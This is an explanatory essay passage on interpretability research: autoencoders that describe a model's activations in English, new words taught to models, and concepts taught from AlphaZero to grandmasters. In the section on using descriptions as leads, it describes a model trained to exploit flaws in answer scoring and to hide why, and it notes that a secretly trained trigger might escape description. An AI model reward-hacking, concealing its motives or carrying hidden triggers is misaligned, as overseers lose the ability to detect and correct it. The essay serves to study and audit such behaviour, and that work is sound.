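Bazzani and Mossing's most relevant results, from November 2026, concern what they call latent knowledge. They asked Qwen3 how old a blogger was, in which period an old book was written, or what native language the writer of an English essay had, after removing documents that gave the answer away. Sometimes Qwen3 saw the blog post, book or essay, and sometimes it saw only an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen3's activations at four to eight random points in the document. They tried 32 ways of asking each question, and for almost all of them Qwen3 was more accurate when it saw the descriptions than when it saw the document.

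This answers part of Li and colleagues' objection. The same model answered in both conditions, so the descriptions must have provided something it failed to extract from the whole text. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a larger model, did much better than Qwen3 from the text alone, so the information was in the text. Qwen3's activations encoded it, but Qwen3 did not use it in its answers. "Her first language is Korean" contains no difficult concepts, so here too something other than vocabulary kept the content out of the model's reports.

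In the same study, the autoencoders became much better early in training at describing the period of a book and the method behind a piece of mental arithmetic. They then became worse at both while their reconstructions kept improving, so a better reconstruction score did not guarantee a better description. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaced useful information with whatever helped to reconstruct the activation. Rewarding true claims throughout training reduced false ones, mainly by making the verbaliser vaguer. Rewarding true claims for a short time at the end worked better.

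They also suggest that descriptions lack some information because the activation lacks it. Their autoencoders could partly detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, but no change to the training helped. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders and similar tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's answer. What a model would do under other conditions may depend on its whole network and not be stored at any single point, which would be another limit on description unrelated to English.

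People use the descriptions as leads. Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in how AI companies score answers, for example by adding chocolate to every recipe, and to hide why it did so. Without access to the training data, an AI investigator with an autoencoder found the reason in 12% to 15% of attempts. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3%. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that translating internal activity into text is turning out to be feasible, and that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic already runs in production. But his team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

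### New words for what machines represent

Everything the autoencoders have found so far has an English description, partly because the method can only produce descriptions in existing words. A trigger that somebody has secretly trained into a model, for instance, might affect its behaviour without the model being able to describe it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know whether an autoencoder would find it.

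In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should invent words for such cases. They start from the premise that humans and machines divide up the world differently. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a 2016 game, its 37th move astonished experts. The program may have recognised a pattern for which human players had no concept. Even where a human word seems to fit, it may mislead. A network might have something like a concept of positive sentiment that differs systematically from ours, and calling it "sentiment" makes the differences easy to overlook. Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder.

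A good word also has to be general enough to use again but specific enough to be informative. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, and "thing" applies to so much that it conveys almost nothing. A full list of a network's numbers is too specific, like a word for that arrangement of chairs. Hewitt and colleagues want words between these extremes, like "fork" and "pin" in chess.

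They consider the objection that combinations of existing words are enough, and they largely concede it. They say that a long description may be possible for any concept, but that it would be clumsy. Without the word "house", you would have to explain what you meant every time, and you could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This argument is about efficiency and doesn't support the "can't" in their title. If a paragraph can convey a machine's concept, then shared vocabulary can already express it, only at greater length.

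### Teaching a model a word

In later experiments, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught new words to a small Gemma model with 4 billion parameters (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025). A token enters a model as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a new token, paired requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" with answers of a certain kind, and adjusted only the new token's embedding until the model produced such answers.

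They then asked the model what the word meant, although they had never trained it on a definition. To check the reply, they put it into the request in place of the new word and looked at whether it had the same effect. If *b* is the model's usual score on some measure, *t* the score of the training answers and *x* the score with the word or its replacement, the share of the gap that it closes is

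(*x* − *b*) / (*t* − *b*)

For example, the model normally wrote 787 words, and the training answers for "short" averaged 90. A word that brought the model down to 90 would close 100% of the gap.

| What the word stood for | New word | Model's long description | First synonym it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
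| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 25% |

On average, then, the model could describe most of the word's effect on it in English when it could use more than one word. It did badly with the frequent use of "like", even though all seven concepts are easy to express in English, since the researchers had used English instructions to get the training answers from another model. The experiment shows that a model can learn a word from examples and then explain it, but it doesn't test a concept that people have no words for.

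Hewitt and colleagues found what they call a machine-only synonym, an English word that two models understood in a way people do not. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word that stood for single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". When they then asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never encountered the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4.

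This matters for the autoencoders because a description can use ordinary English words that have a different meaning for the model that reads it. Paraphrasing is supposed to reveal such words, but in Denamganaï's experiment a model closely related to the autoencoder wrote the paraphrases, and it may have interpreted the words in the same way. Paraphrases written by people would be a stricter test.

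### Chess ideas without names

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people concepts from AlphaZero without using words. AlphaZero is a program that became better at chess than any human by playing only against itself. The researchers looked for vectors in its activations that corresponded to particular plans, meaning sequences of moves with a common purpose. Among the vectors that met their conditions for a plan, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave out anything irrelevant.

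The researchers kept a concept only if it passed two further tests. Another AI system without the concept had to be able to learn it and use it to choose moves, and the concept's vector had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They then found positions that illustrated each concept and turned them into puzzles.

Four leading grandmasters, all world champions at some point, tried puzzles before and after seeing AlphaZero's solutions to examples. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards. In one position, AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on one side of the board, while most players would capture on the other side, where the attack is already under way.

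Only four players took part, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Still, the result suggests that people can learn a concept from a machine without having a name for it, much as Anna's brother could learn a smell from a cup of coffee. The coffee gave him only a sample of the smell, but the grandmasters came closer to learning a concept, because they had to apply what they had learned to positions they had not seen before.

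These ideas may never have been beyond human vocabulary. Any club player understands the phrase "regroup the pieces on the queenside." Schut and colleagues say that the concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that break with the usual human principles. The grandmasters apparently lacked a sense of *when* such a plan is good, which a name alone would not have given them. Schut and colleagues had also selected the concepts for being teachable, so the grandmasters' success does not show whether people could learn the discarded ones.
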